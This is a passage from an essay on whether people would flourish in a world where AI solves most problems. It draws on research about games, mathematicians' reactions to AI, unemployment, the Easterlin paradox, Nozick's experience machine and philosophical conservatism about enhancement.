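Players were therefore learning from the machines that were beating them. But the study used a program to score moves, so players who copied the programs would score well. It also measured the quality of decisions, which can improve while players enjoy the game less.

Go AI, which Lee had called undefeatable, turned out to have weaknesses. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games using a strategy that another program had found. He could not have found the flaw so easily on his own.

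A machine's superiority at a game need not drive people away from it. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a program on an ordinary phone can now beat any human. Yet Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million members in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. These figures count accounts rather than active players, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* brought in newcomers, so the growth does not show that chess programs made the game more popular.

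Chess also illustrates Suits's definition. Websites close the accounts of members who secretly consult an engine, because the rules now forbid that efficient means of winning. Almost all members of these sites had always known that somebody could beat them. Lee lost far more to the machine than an amateur does, because he had spent his life trying to be the person nobody could beat. In a solved world, many scientists, doctors and carers would be closer to Lee's position, because they would also lose the chance to produce results that other people need, which amateur players never had.

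### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematics is a better test of this, because mathematicians produce results that others use. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) describes how mathematicians reacted after OpenAI announced in September 2026 an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In October the company released hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts across many fields of mathematics.

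Hugo Duminil-Copin, a mathematician, said that the release had "annihilated" his field. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in 2026, had already predicted that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years and would propose insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman reports that many younger researchers now wonder whether a career in mathematics still makes sense. But Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, argued in one of them that there had never been a better time to enter the subject.

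Klainerman agrees with Sanderson and calls Tsimerman's confident predictions irresponsible. He thinks the main purpose of mathematics is understanding, and that a proof can settle a question without providing much of it. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula of a certain kind can solve equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois later explained why, in terms of symmetries among the solutions, and his explanation transformed algebra. Klainerman's own proof about the stability of black holes is well over two thousand pages long, and he says he can think of no more important goal than finding a shorter one that reveals the essential mechanisms.

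His essay is one mathematician's argument and mostly quotes prominent people, so it cannot show how common each reaction is. His optimism also rests largely on his belief that people will still be needed to create new concepts and decide which questions matter, which would leave mathematicians with necessary work. If Tsimerman is right, people will be needed for this work only temporarily, and mathematicians will eventually have to decide whether they would do mathematics as a game.

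Part of mathematics would survive the change well. Someone who wants to understand a proof has to do the understanding, at least until machines can load knowledge into a brain. But once somebody has proved a theorem, the next person who proves it has not settled anything, whereas two chess players can start a fresh game every evening. Mathematicians could agree to work without looking at the machines' answers, as crossword solvers do, but they would be accepting an unnecessary obstacle.

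Klainerman also worries about how people would learn to enjoy mathematics. Doctoral students usually begin by extending other people's work, but they can now ask an AI to do much of this and get results without developing the understanding the training is meant to provide. Experts who already love mathematics may be happy to study machine proofs, but beginners may never learn enough to see the appeal.

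### Motivation after help from a machine

Orwell thought nobody would willingly use a slow method when a quick one was available. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in four online experiments with 3,562 participants, reported in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (*Scientific Reports*). Some participants did a task, such as writing a post or an email, with generative AI and then did a different task alone. Others did both tasks alone.

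The AI helped people do better on the first task, but the improvement did not carry over to the second. People who went from working with AI to working alone felt more in control, but their motivation from the work itself fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by an average of 20%, according to the researchers' summary in the *Harvard Business Review*. People who worked alone throughout changed little.

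The result gives Orwell some support. If one assisted task makes the next unassisted one feel duller, a person surrounded by perfect machines might find it hard to enjoy making a table by hand. But the researchers chose the tasks, and few people write emails for fun. Someone who walks for pleasure may not find walking duller after a bus ride. The experiments also measured only what people felt shortly afterwards, so they cannot show whether the effect would fade once people got used to deciding when to accept help.

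### Losing a job without losing the money

People who lose their jobs usually lose both their income and their daily structure. A world that had solved its problems would take away only the structure, so evidence that unemployed people are unhappy means little here unless researchers separate the effects of the two losses.

*Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, 1933) describes an Austrian village after its textile mill had closed and left most families without work. The villagers had more time to read, and the local library stopped charging for loans, yet the number of loans fell by about half between 1929 and 1931. Jahoda later argued that a job provides a timetable, contact with other people and a shared purpose as well as pay. But these families were also short of food, and hungry people may not feel like reading, so the study does not separate the effects of losing work from those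 of poverty.

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that separated income from work. The researchers assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh to receive paid work, a weekly payment of equal value without having to work, or neither. Paid work improved psychological wellbeing substantially more than the money alone. When offered the chance to continue temporarily without pay, 66% of the workers were willing.

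This is strong evidence that work can be worth having for reasons other than income, but weaker evidence that the work has to be *necessary*. People in the camps had very few ways to spend a day, so a choir or a football league might have helped too. No group in the experiment received the money along with a demanding game.

Research from richer countries suggests that the harm of unemployment depends partly on what counts as a good life. In *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day* (2010), Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues asked employed and unemployed Germans to reconstruct the previous day and say how they felt during each activity. The unemployed were less satisfied with their lives and enjoyed similar activities less. But they spent more of the day on pleasant activities, so the two groups felt about equally good on average over the day. Unemployment would therefore seem a large loss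 to someone who cares about people's own judgements of their lives, but a small one to a hedonist who counts only these feelings.

Retirement shows how much those judgements depend on other people's expectations. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb followed Germans over many years and found that long-term unemployed people became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although their days hardly changed. People who retired straight from a job were, on average, about as satisfied as before. The researchers suggest that this is because people expect the unemployed to work but don't expect pensioners to. If that is right, much of the misery of unemployment comes from failing to meet a norm, and a world in which nobody had a job might not have that norm.

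Pensioners are still a poor guide to deep redundancy, because they have lost only one of many necessary activities and can look back on decades of being useful. Chess players who have jobs may enjoy the game partly because it is a break from work. If so, a study of people who still have necessary tasks will overestimate how satisfying games would be on their own. Such a study could also underestimate it, because people raised in a culture that admires work may be worse at living without it than people who never learned to admire it.

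## Why satisfied wants may not make better lives

Even if people in a solved world find enough to do and get everything else they want, their lives could be no better than lives today. They might get so used to their good fortune that it stops pleasing them, run out of things to want, or feel satisfied without having what they originally wanted. These are separate problems, and solving one may not solve the others. For example, a person could be thrilled with a marriage that exists only in their imagination, and making the marriage real might not keep them from getting bored with it.

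### Getting used to better technology

The philosopher Nicholas Agar writes on his website that people accept as normal the technologies that exist as they grow up, which he calls "hedonic normalisation". People usually imagine they would be delighted to wake up in a far more advanced century, but Agar thinks this is a poor guide to how happy people born in that century will be.

Agar gives examples in *Why a technologically enhanced future will not be as good* (2015), an article on Oxford University Press's blog. A petrol car would have seemed a miracle to a Roman, is boring to a New Yorker today, and might seem primitive and disgusting to someone living in Cairo in the 23rd century. People make the same mistake about the past. A visitor from our time would hate the dung, rotting vegetables and flies that covered the streets of Pompeii. Agar thinks they affected the Pompeians far less, because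 the Pompeians had grown up with them.

When a reader asked why the Pompeians would have wanted cleaner streets if they were used to dirty ones, Agar answered that people can get used to something without finding it perfect. He added that technological progress clearly makes things better, and that he objects only to people overstating how much.

The effect depends on when a technology arrives in a person's life. An adult who starts taking Trikafta can compare her breathing with the year before. A child who has taken it since infancy has no such memory, and may think about the drug as rarely as other children do about their vaccinations. Agar therefore argues in HuffPost that new technologies can benefit the individuals who acquire them without making society happier over time.

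He also thinks that people who overestimate how much progress will add to wellbeing will take too many risks to get it. His worry fits Jones's model of AI, in which people should accept much less risk of extinction if extra consumption quickly loses its value.

### The dispute over income and happiness

If each generation gets used to what it has, economic growth should do little for happiness in the long run. Economists have argued about this since 1974, when Richard Easterlin, the first economist to study happiness data, described what others now call the Easterlin Paradox. The paradox, as stated in *The Easterlin Paradox* (Easterlin and O'Connor, 2025), is that richer people and richer countries are happier at any given time, but happiness does not trend upward as incomes grow. Easterlin's original evidence about change over time came only from the United States.

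Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers are the best-known economists who disagree with Easterlin. In work with Daniel Sacks quoted by the American magazine Reason, they conclude that "the world has gotten happier" in recent decades and attribute nearly all of the gain to GDP growth. Reason calculates that world income per person rose from about $3,000 in 1970 to more than $8,000. The main exception the economists found was the United States, the country Easterlin had started with.

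*The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026), a later paper with the same main title, defends Easterlin with data from up to 123 countries. Even with the largest effect in these data, a country would have to grow by an extra percentage point every year for about 100 years to raise its average happiness by one point, on survey scales of roughly ten points.

That figure is less discouraging than it sounds, because one point is a large change in a population's average, and a century of such growth would make the country about 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been. World income per person grew by about the same factor in the period that *Reason* describes. But O'Connor also reports that the relationship was statistically insignificant in both developed and less-developed countries. The data are therefore consistent with growth having either no lasting effect on happiness or a moderate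 one.

Some countries fit Easterlin's view well. Nigeria's GDP per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, while average life satisfaction fell. India's economy grew fast while happiness stagnated. Brazil's GDP more than doubled, but happiness rose only modestly. Happiness did rise with income in South Africa and Russia, but South Africa was also ending apartheid and Russia was leaving communism behind, so growth may not have been the cause.

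Much of the disagreement is about which years and countries to count. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, so a short run of data can make growth look more beneficial than it is. O'Connor therefore wants to compare trends over at least ten years, preferably longer. O'Connor also sets apart 13 countries, such as Slovenia, where surveys began only after communism had collapsed and so recorded a recovery. Setting them apart is reasonable, but it removes some of the clearest cases of income and happiness rising together. O'Connor replies that even among these 13, happiness did not recover faster where the economy grew faster.

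*The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026) uses Gallup surveys from more than 150 countries between 2009 and 2019. This coverage is unusually wide, but the period is barely long enough to meet O'Connor's minimum. O'Connor notes that Oparina had earlier found a stronger short-run relationship between income and happiness in poor countries, which is compatible with Easterlin's claim about the long run.

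Even if Easterlin is right, hedonic normalisation may not be the explanation. People also compare themselves with one another. A man whose income doubles may feel rich for years if his neighbours' incomes stay the same, but no richer than before if theirs double too. Growth can also cause pollution, congestion or a loss of trust, which can offset its benefits. Or people may be happier than before but give the same ratings because they have become stricter about what counts as a seven out of ten.

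A solved world could remove some of these possible causes, such as pollution, but people in it could still envy each other. O'Connor cites research by Mikucka and colleagues that found growth was more likely to accompany rising happiness where inequality was stable or falling and social ties did not weaken. If that is right, happiness can rise with growth, and how a society shares its wealth may matter more than how quickly it gets rich.

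Happier Lives Institute's *Will faster economic growth make us happier?* treats the paradox as a challenge to the economist Tyler Cowen's case for raising the long-run rate of growth. The paradox also challenges some critics of growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues for moving beyond growth partly on the grounds that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people's needs are met. O'Connor considers this threshold a misconception that comes mostly from comparing countries at one time. If it were real, growth should have made Nigerians much happier, but it hasn't.

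### What surveys of happiness leave out

People who get used to a medicine still benefit from it. The Pompeians may not have minded their streets much, but they could still catch diseases there.

Suppose people with cystic fibrosis rate their lives at 7 out of 10 both before and after a new drug, because they soon take it for granted. If the drug raises their life expectancy from 46 to 65 years, matching the rise in the American registry figures, each can expect 19 more years at 7. The yearly ratings add up to 322 before the drug and 455 after it. The average is still 7, so a survey that reported only the average would miss the improvement, and it would also leave out people who died in infancy.

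The case for medical progress therefore holds even if Easterlin is entirely right, but it is a weaker defence of growth in general. O'Connor reports Easterlin's view that gains in life expectancy came from the spread of health and sanitation technologies and did not depend on GDP growth. Someone persuaded by this would favour clean water and vaccines over whatever would raise output fastest.

### Running out of things to want

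People who live very long lives in a solved world might face a different problem, boredom. The British philosopher Bernard Williams described it in his essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973), named after a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. The play's heroine, Elina Makropulos, has taken an elixir that has kept her 42 for 300 years. She has become bored, cold and indifferent to everything. She refuses to take the elixir again, and dies.

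Williams thought Elina was bored because she had no categorical desires left. These are desires that give people a reason to go on living, such as a wish to finish a book or to see a child grow up. Other desires depend on the assumption that one will be alive. A man who expects to see the winter wants a warm coat, but wanting it gives him no reason to live until winter.

Williams thought that a person who lived for ever would face a dilemma. If her character stays the same, everything that could mean something to someone of that character will eventually have happened to her, and she will be bored. If her character changes enough to keep life interesting, the later person may care about nothing that matters to her now. She would have little reason to look forward to that person's life as her own.

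One reply is that people don't use up every pleasure. The philosopher John Martin Fischer distinguishes pleasures that people want only once or a few times from pleasures they keep returning to, such as good food, sex and music. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove that she can may never want to climb it again, but most people still want good dinners after eating many of them. If a listener has 365 favourite pieces of music and each sounds fresh again after a year, she can enjoy one every day for ever.

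A follower of Williams may doubt that this is enough to live for. Elina could presumably still taste her dinner, but nothing made it matter to her whether she was there to eat it. Many old people, however, look forward to small pleasures and count them among their reasons to go on living, so the line between the two kinds of desire may not be sharp enough for the argument to work.

Another reply is that people can acquire new interests gradually. A girl who wants to drive trains may become a nurse at 40 and a devoted gardener at 80. The gardener's life might have bored the girl, but nobody thinks she therefore had no reason to grow up. If a change of interests made a future life worthless to the person who would live it, the later years of many ordinary lives would be worthless too.

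The reply is weaker over longer periods. A woman who kept only half of her attachments each century would have less than a thousandth of them left after 1,000 years, even if she welcomed every change. People will disagree about whether she has had one long and varied life or has slowly been replaced by somebody else. Tsuruta's *The Makropulos Case Reconsidered* criticises the view that a human life has to be finite and concludes that an immortal life can be desirable. Some people could still be like Elina, since a life that one person finds endlessly absorbing could exhaust another in a century.

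Williams's argument also gives people no reason to refuse a longer life that they are free to end. If boredom would set in after 1,000 years, someone who died at 80 would still have missed 920 years worth having. The dilemma is most serious for people who cannot end their lives.

A solved world could exhaust some categorical desires even if nobody lived longer. Mill imagined such a loss when he asked himself whether he would be happy if all his reforms were achieved. New interests are the obvious remedy, and a reformer who has a family and loves music will find them more easily than one who cared only about the cause.

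### Satisfaction without its object

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), hardly anyone is bored or dissatisfied for long. The World State grows people in bottles, sorts them into castes and conditions them from before birth to like the lives it has planned. It provides sport, casual sex and soma, a drug that removes unhappiness. Mustapha Mond, one of the world's controllers, explains that people get what they want and never want what they can't get. John, an outsider who grew up reading Shakespeare, answers that he is claiming "the right to be unhappy".

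Most readers side with John, but the novel gives them many reasons to. The state deliberately stunts the lower castes, suppresses science and literature that might unsettle people, and exiles those who ask too many questions. A reader who dislikes the World State may be objecting only to its tyranny, and not to the idea of a free society whose members were equally content.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine" thought experiment involves no tyranny. In the 1989 version, which Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces, friendly beings from another galaxy offer people a machine that can give them any experience they want. Inside, they can seem to write a great poem, bring about world peace, or love someone who loves them back. They enter for life and forget that they entered. Everyone gets the same offer, so nobody has to stay outside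 to help others.

Huxley and Nozick describe different ways people can be satisfied without having what is worth wanting. Huxley's citizens get what they want, but the state has made them want less. People in Nozick's machine may want friendship and achievement as much as anyone does, but they get only the experience of having them.

If only experiences affect how well a life goes, everyone should plug into Nozick's experience machine, but most people say they wouldn't. Moore's case of the person with imaginary friends has a similar purpose, but Nozick's presents a choice that researchers can put to the public. The refusals do not prove that contact with reality is good in itself, just as the popularity of wealth does not prove that everyone ought to value wealth. Nozick's defenders make the more modest argument that the value of contact with reality best explains why so many people want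 it, and the experiments test whether another explanation is better.

### What people choose when the question changes

Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in philosophy, reversed the choice. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door, tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like him to unplug you.

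De Brigard gave groups of students different descriptions of their life outside the machine. Among those told they were in a maximum-security prison, 87% preferred to stay in the machine. Half of those told they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco also preferred to stay, as did roughly half of those given no details. If people valued reality as highly as Nozick's readers seemed to, nearly everyone in the Monaco group should have chosen to leave. De Brigard attributed the results to status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for keeping things as they are.

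Each group had only 24 students, and status quo bias is not the only explanation, since leaving the machine would have meant giving up every relationship they had known. The philosopher Basil Smith asked a similar question of a more varied sample in two countries, emphasising that people would have to start their lives over, and 71% preferred to stay. Loyalty to friends is hardly an irrational bias, although someone who learns that those friends were part of a program may doubt that there is anyone to be loyal to.

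In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tried to remove the bias in both directions. When he gave students Nozick's original scenario, 84% chose reality. He then asked others what would be best for a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half of his life in a machine and half in reality, and who had nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. About 55% said Boris should choose the machine.

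Support for the machine was thus about 40 percentage points higher than in Nozick's version. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) attributes 16 of those points to clearing up distracting details, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to dividing the stranger's past evenly between machine and reality. Many people who refuse Nozick's machine may therefore be worrying about things he asked them to ignore, such as whether it will break down.

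Weijers also tested the importance of relationships. He offered 140 Americans a permanent place in a machine of their own, and 42% said it would be best for them to accept. He told another 101 that their family and friends had all decided to enter separate machines, and 68% said they should accept. These results come from a slide presentation, but the difference is large. For many people, much of the appeal of reality seems to be the people they share it with.

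The philosopher Richard Rowland objected that Boris's choice is still about pleasure as well as reality, because the machine offers him a much more enjoyable life. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people, 73 said he should choose the real life. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* criticises the study for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. It also objects that Boris loses nothing by choosing reality, so even someone who is almost sure that only pleasure matters should choose it, in case they are wrong. Rowland had asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference.

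Rowland thinks many people value both pleasure and reality but give more weight to pleasure. This could produce all of these answers. Suppose contact with reality is worth as much to someone as 3 points of enjoyment. She will choose a real life with 5 points of enjoyment over a machine life with 7, because 5 + 3 is more than 7. She will choose the machine if it offers 9, and reality whenever the two lives offer equal enjoyment.

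If most people think this way, the machine does not refute hedonism as decisively as philosophers once supposed, but the experiments do not support hedonism either. De Brigard (2025) still disagrees, pointing in *Reality Doesn't Matter* to virtual environments such as Second Life, where users already find meaning. But those users usually know they are in a virtual world, and many of the people they meet there are real.

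Most of a solved world would differ from the machine for the same reason. Its residents could have real friends and true beliefs about them. The experiments are more relevant to the parts of that world that would rely on illusion, such as a companion that seems to love its owner but feels nothing.

### Editing boredom and desire

People in a solved world could also change how they respond to their lives. They could switch off hedonic normalisation, so that a hot shower felt as good on the ten-thousandth morning as on the first. Elina Makropulos could remove her boredom. People who still wanted something they could not have could remove the desire.

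These changes would end the complaints, but someone can stop complaining without being better off. Boredom is also useful because it prompts people to leave activities they no longer get anything from. Someone who couldn't feel bored might count floor tiles for a century without ever wanting to stop.

Hedonists should say that the tile-counter is doing well if he enjoys the counting enough. They could still object that he might enjoy something else more, or that he is neglecting somebody who needs him. But on their view, nothing is wrong with his happiness itself.

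Editing desires causes more trouble for desire-satisfaction theories. Suppose a woman wants to be healthy, have a close family, keep a garden and compose a great symphony, and gets everything except the symphony. If a doctor removes her wish to compose, the share of her desires that are satisfied rises from 75% to 100%, although she has gained nothing she wanted. A theorist could instead count the number of satisfied desires, which would stay at three. But by that measure, the doctor could improve her life enormously by giving her 1,000 new, easily satisfied desires, such as wanting the sun to rise on each of the next 1,000 days.

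Derek Parfit made a similar objection in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined giving someone a lifetime supply of a drug that brings no pleasure but causes a very strong desire for another dose every morning. The addict would have many strong desires and satisfy them all, yet few people would want to become addicted.

A desire theorist can answer that people also have desires about what to want. The composer may want to go on wanting to write her symphony, and the addict would have preferred never to start. This explains why it would be wrong to change what they want against their will. It is less helpful for Huxley's citizens, who never had any other desires for the conditioning to override.

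Desire theorists' best and usual objection to the experience machine is that plugging in would be bad for most people because most people want to live in contact with reality. But if technology could remove that want beforehand, desire theorists would also have no objection left on behalf of the person who plugged in.

Objective-list theorists can say that the tile-counter, the addict and the person in the machine all lack things that would make their lives better, whether or not they want them. That matches what many people feel about these cases. But these theorists must also tell someone who is perfectly content that her life is going badly, and explain how something she would never enjoy or want could be good for her. Believing she is missing something would not entitle anyone to force it on her.

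Public support for editing seems to depend on how much it changes. *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) reports that support rose from 29% for the machine to 53% for a pill that gave people pleasant experiences. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* suggests that more people accepted the pill because it changes how they feel without changing how they perceive the world. It also reports a study by Inglis at a Chinese university, which described a future where every sentient being feels constant pleasure, like the high from heroin, without an imaginary world. Only 5.3% called it a good future that people should want to achieve. Some of the others may have been disgusted by the idea or assumed it would be dull, so the result is weak evidence about whether such pleasure would be good for those who felt it.

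Nearly everyone should welcome some edits. When Mill was depressed, a treatment that restored his interest in poetry and in other people would have reconnected him with good things already there. A treatment that made him content to care about nothing would also have ended his misery. If the two were equally pleasant, a hedonist has to call them equally good for him, while an objective-list theorist can prefer the first.

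A treatment that ended a grandfather's boredom could let him enjoy reading his granddaughter the same story for the hundredth time. It could also leave him just as happy looking at a blank wall, and he might stop reading to her.

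## Whether improvement can justify replacing what people already value

Suppose a town has an old theatre worth 10 on some scale of value, and could build one worth 12 if it pulled the old one down. Anyone who judges by total value should want the new theatre, because the town would gain 2. But people who loved the old theatre would lose it and get a different one, rather than an improved version of the one they loved.

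People in a solved world could alter human nature at will. They might exchange their tempers, talents and tastes for better ones, or raise children who shared few of their concerns. Total value could rise with each change until nothing that matters to anyone alive today was left. Whether that would be a loss depends on whether people have a reason to keep valuable things apart from maximizing total value.

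### Cohen's conservatism about value

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. He was on the political left, and his conservatism concerns value rather than party politics.

Cohen's argument starts from the difference between valuing a thing and valuing the amount of value it carries. Someone who cares only about the amount has no reason to keep a theatre if a replacement would carry more value. Cohen objected that this attitude makes every valuable thing dispensable.

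In *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that includes the paper, Bader (2013) identifies three grounds for the bias. A thing can have "particular value" as the particular valuable thing it is, or "personal value" because of its relationship to someone. The third ground is that people should accept some things as given rather than treat them as material to shape.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate particular value with an imaginary case in which Michelangelo has carved his David from a unique material, then realises he could reuse the material for an even more beautiful statue of Eve. On Cohen's view, he should leave David alone, even if everyone agrees Eve would be better. Their example of personal value is a wedding dress that its owner would not exchange for a finer one.

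The biblical story of Job shows that counting only totals can miss a loss. God lets Satan destroy Job's family and wealth, and later gives him ten more children and twice as many animals as before. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) says that Job still had reason to regret the replacement of his family, because new children do not make up for the deaths of the first ones.

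The bias is not absolute. In Bader's formulation, people should replace a thing only if:

value of the replacement − value of the existing thing > particular value of the existing thing

If the old theatre has a particular value of 3, a new theatre worth 12 does not justify demolishing it, but one worth 14 does. Pugh and colleagues explain that, on this view, people should regret losing the old theatre even when demolition is justified.

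The bias doesn't protect injustice either, because it applies only to things that have value. Good and bad things often come together, as in Cohen's example of ancient Egypt, which had both the pyramids and slavery. Nebel thinks the injustice matters more in most such cases than preserving what is valuable, although people may still have reason to regret what they lose.

Bader doubts that extra value for existing things explains why they are irreplaceable. A new theatre would get the same bonus once the town had built it. Suppose the council could build a theatre worth 12 or one worth 14, and wrongly chooses the first. It should now keep that theatre, because replacing it would gain only 2. It sounds odd that the council shouldn't correct its mistake, but similar cases are familiar in families. A couple may have had good reasons to wait before having a child, yet once they have a daughter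 they don't wish for a different one.

His question about bad things is harder to answer. If existing good things deserve extra protection, existing bad things might deserve extra hostility. A prison worth −10 would then count as −13, so replacing it with one worth −12 would look like progress. Once built, the new prison would count as −15, so the town should replace it with one worth −14, and so on. To avoid this, a conservative has to explain why the bias applies only to good things.

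History may explain much of the appeal of these examples. Pugh and colleagues change their story so that Michelangelo has only just finished Eve when he thinks of a still better statue. Destroying Eve now seems much easier to justify, even though she exists and is beautiful, because she has no long history of being admired. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) similarly argues that consequentialists can explain many such cases by treating historical significance as a source of final value. On this account, the town undervalued the old theatre when it gave it only 10.

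Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, gives a psychological reason instead. People become attached to things that are part of their lives, and breaking an attachment is painful. But if avoiding pain were the only reason to keep the theatre, the town could remove that reason by erasing everyone's attachment before the demolition. Few people who love a place would accept that as a solution.

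### Changing people

Cohen also applies his view to human beings. In a passage that Pugh and colleagues quote, he imagines a man who keeps replacing defective parts of his flesh, including some of his brain, with perfect artificial ones, and calls this "a ghastly scenario". He then considers using genetics to eliminate envy. He says he would not want to remove all of humanity's bad features, partly because they help make people the particular creatures we cherish.

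Someone with an artificial hip may find the first example less ghastly. Pugh and colleagues argue that Cohen's view does not support a general objection to human enhancement, and that it may favour enhancements that preserve valuable features of people. For instance, a drug that kept an old man's memory intact would help to conserve him.

*Weak transhumanism* (Brennan, 2023) summarises the argument of Agar's book *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which improves people's abilities to a level within or just beyond what is now possible for humans. He opposes radical enhancement, which improves them far beyond that level. His objection concerns the standards by which people judge their lives.

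For example, a woman who has spent 30 years learning the cello and plays every week with three friends might undergo radical enhancement that lets her master any instrument in minutes. Her old struggles would then seem trivial, her friends' playing would bore her, and she would gradually forget their evenings together because they no longer seemed important. Agar thinks a change like this would cut her off from her past so completely that it would effectively kill off her earlier selves.

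Agar argues that people should decide whether to undergo enhancement using the values they have now, rather than values they would acquire through the change, even if an enhanced cellist might be delighted with the result. He also thinks people care about human feats partly because they can relate to them. A listener who has tried to play the cello has some idea of what a great cellist is doing, but may not understand a superhuman performance in the same way.

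One response is that technology has already influenced everyone's present values. *Adapting Ourselves, Instead of the Environment* argues that technology has transformed how people understand themselves, including the perspective from which they decide which values to preserve. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks current values are purely natural. It is a weaker reply to Agar, because the cellist's love of chamber music is still hers even though it depends on an invented instrument.

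The American philosopher Michael Sandel is more concerned with the attitude behind enhancement. In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), he argues that a drive to master everything will erode people's appreciation of what life has given them. He thinks parents, in particular, should be "open to the unbidden", meaning they should welcome qualities they did not choose for their child. McPherson defends a similar appreciation of the given world in *Existential Conservatism*.

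The power to change something affects how people see it even when they leave it alone. Today the parents of a shy boy can love him as he is and regard his temperament as something nobody chose. If they could have made him confident before birth, they could still love him just as much, but his shyness would be something they had decided to allow, and he might ask them why.

Sandel's claim is partly a prediction, and it could be wrong. Trikafta gives people control over a condition they were born with, and an adult who starts taking it may appreciate breathing more. Sandel does not object to treating illness, so he needs to explain why treatment leaves appreciation intact while enhancement destroys it. The difference may be that a sick person's wishes naturally stop at health, while a parent can always want a cleverer child.

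### The reversal test

Objections to enhancement may also get some of their appeal from status quo bias, which De Brigard used to explain why people chose to stay in the experience machine. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a way to detect this bias.

Bostrom and Ord cite a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. Among customers with the reliable supply, 60% chose to keep it and only 6% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Among customers with the unreliable supply, 58% chose to keep it and only 6% chose the reliable one. Bostrom and Ord accept that any single study might have another explanation, but think the evidence as a whole suggests that status quo bias is widespread.

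To look for status quo bias in ethics, Bostrom and Ord suppose that a safe and affordable technology could raise people's intelligence. Critics worry that cleverer people would get bored sooner, compete more fiercely or invent more dangerous weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask these critics whether it would be good to lower people's intelligence instead. Most would presumably say no, which would commit them to the view that the present level of intelligence is better than one slightly higher or lower.

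It would be a remarkable coincidence if a small change in human intelligence, whether up or down, made things worse. If the value of each level of intelligence were the height of a point on a hilly path, very few points would be at the top of a hill. Most would be on a slope, where a step in one direction leads upwards. Under the reversal test, the critics must therefore explain why humanity is at one of these peaks. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

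Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations that a critic might offer.

- **Evolution may already have found the best level.** This is plausible for the size of the heart relative to the body. But evolution favours reproduction rather than good lives, and conditions have changed. Large brains once used scarce food and made birth more dangerous, while people today have plenty of food and can have caesarean sections.
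- **Changing may cost too much.** Americans might be better off with metric units but still not think the switch worth the trouble. Schools would have to adapt to cleverer pupils too, but they would pay that cost once and the benefits would be permanent.
- **The results are uncertain.** They could be unexpectedly good as well as unexpectedly bad. A tribe of early human ancestors who debated whether to become as intelligent as modern people could not have foreseen literature or music.
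- **The enhanced person might no longer be the same person.** A sufficiently radical enhancement could be bad for the person who existed before it. But children change profoundly as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them.

Some preferences for the present pass the test. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and people would need new clothes, buildings and vehicles. Sandel's view may also pass, because he seems to think that parents already have too much influence over what their children are like, so he would welcome a reduction.

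The double reversal test takes all four explanations into account. Imagine that a poison gets into the water supply and nobody can remove it. It will cause mild brain damage, lowering average intelligence from 100 to 95 on some scale. Scientists have a gene therapy that permanently adds 5 points, which would keep the average at 100, and nearly everyone would agree to use it.

Many years later, the poison starts to disappear. The damage heals while the therapy goes on working, so average intelligence will rise to 105. Anyone who thinks this rise would be bad should want to prevent it, for example by putting more poison in the water, which seems absurd. Yet leaving the water clean has the same result as giving the therapy to people who were never poisoned. Bostrom and Ord conclude that if the rise is good in the first case, there is strong reason to think it would be good in the second.

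The numbers are only an illustration, but it matters that the change is small. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the reversal test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a peak is less surprising within a wide range of levels. Agar could therefore accept the extra 5 points and still object to the cellist's transformation. The tests also concern only the consequences of a change, so they do not settle whether someone has a right to impose it. Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlook a way of meeting its burden of proof.

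### When preferring what exists is rational

Nebel uses Cohen's principle to defend some of the people who fail to find a conventional explanation. He does not claim that something is worth keeping just because it exists. Driving on the left, for example, isn't valuable for its own sake, so if a genie offered to switch British traffic to the right with no accidents or expense, many people would say that the current practice is no reason to refuse.

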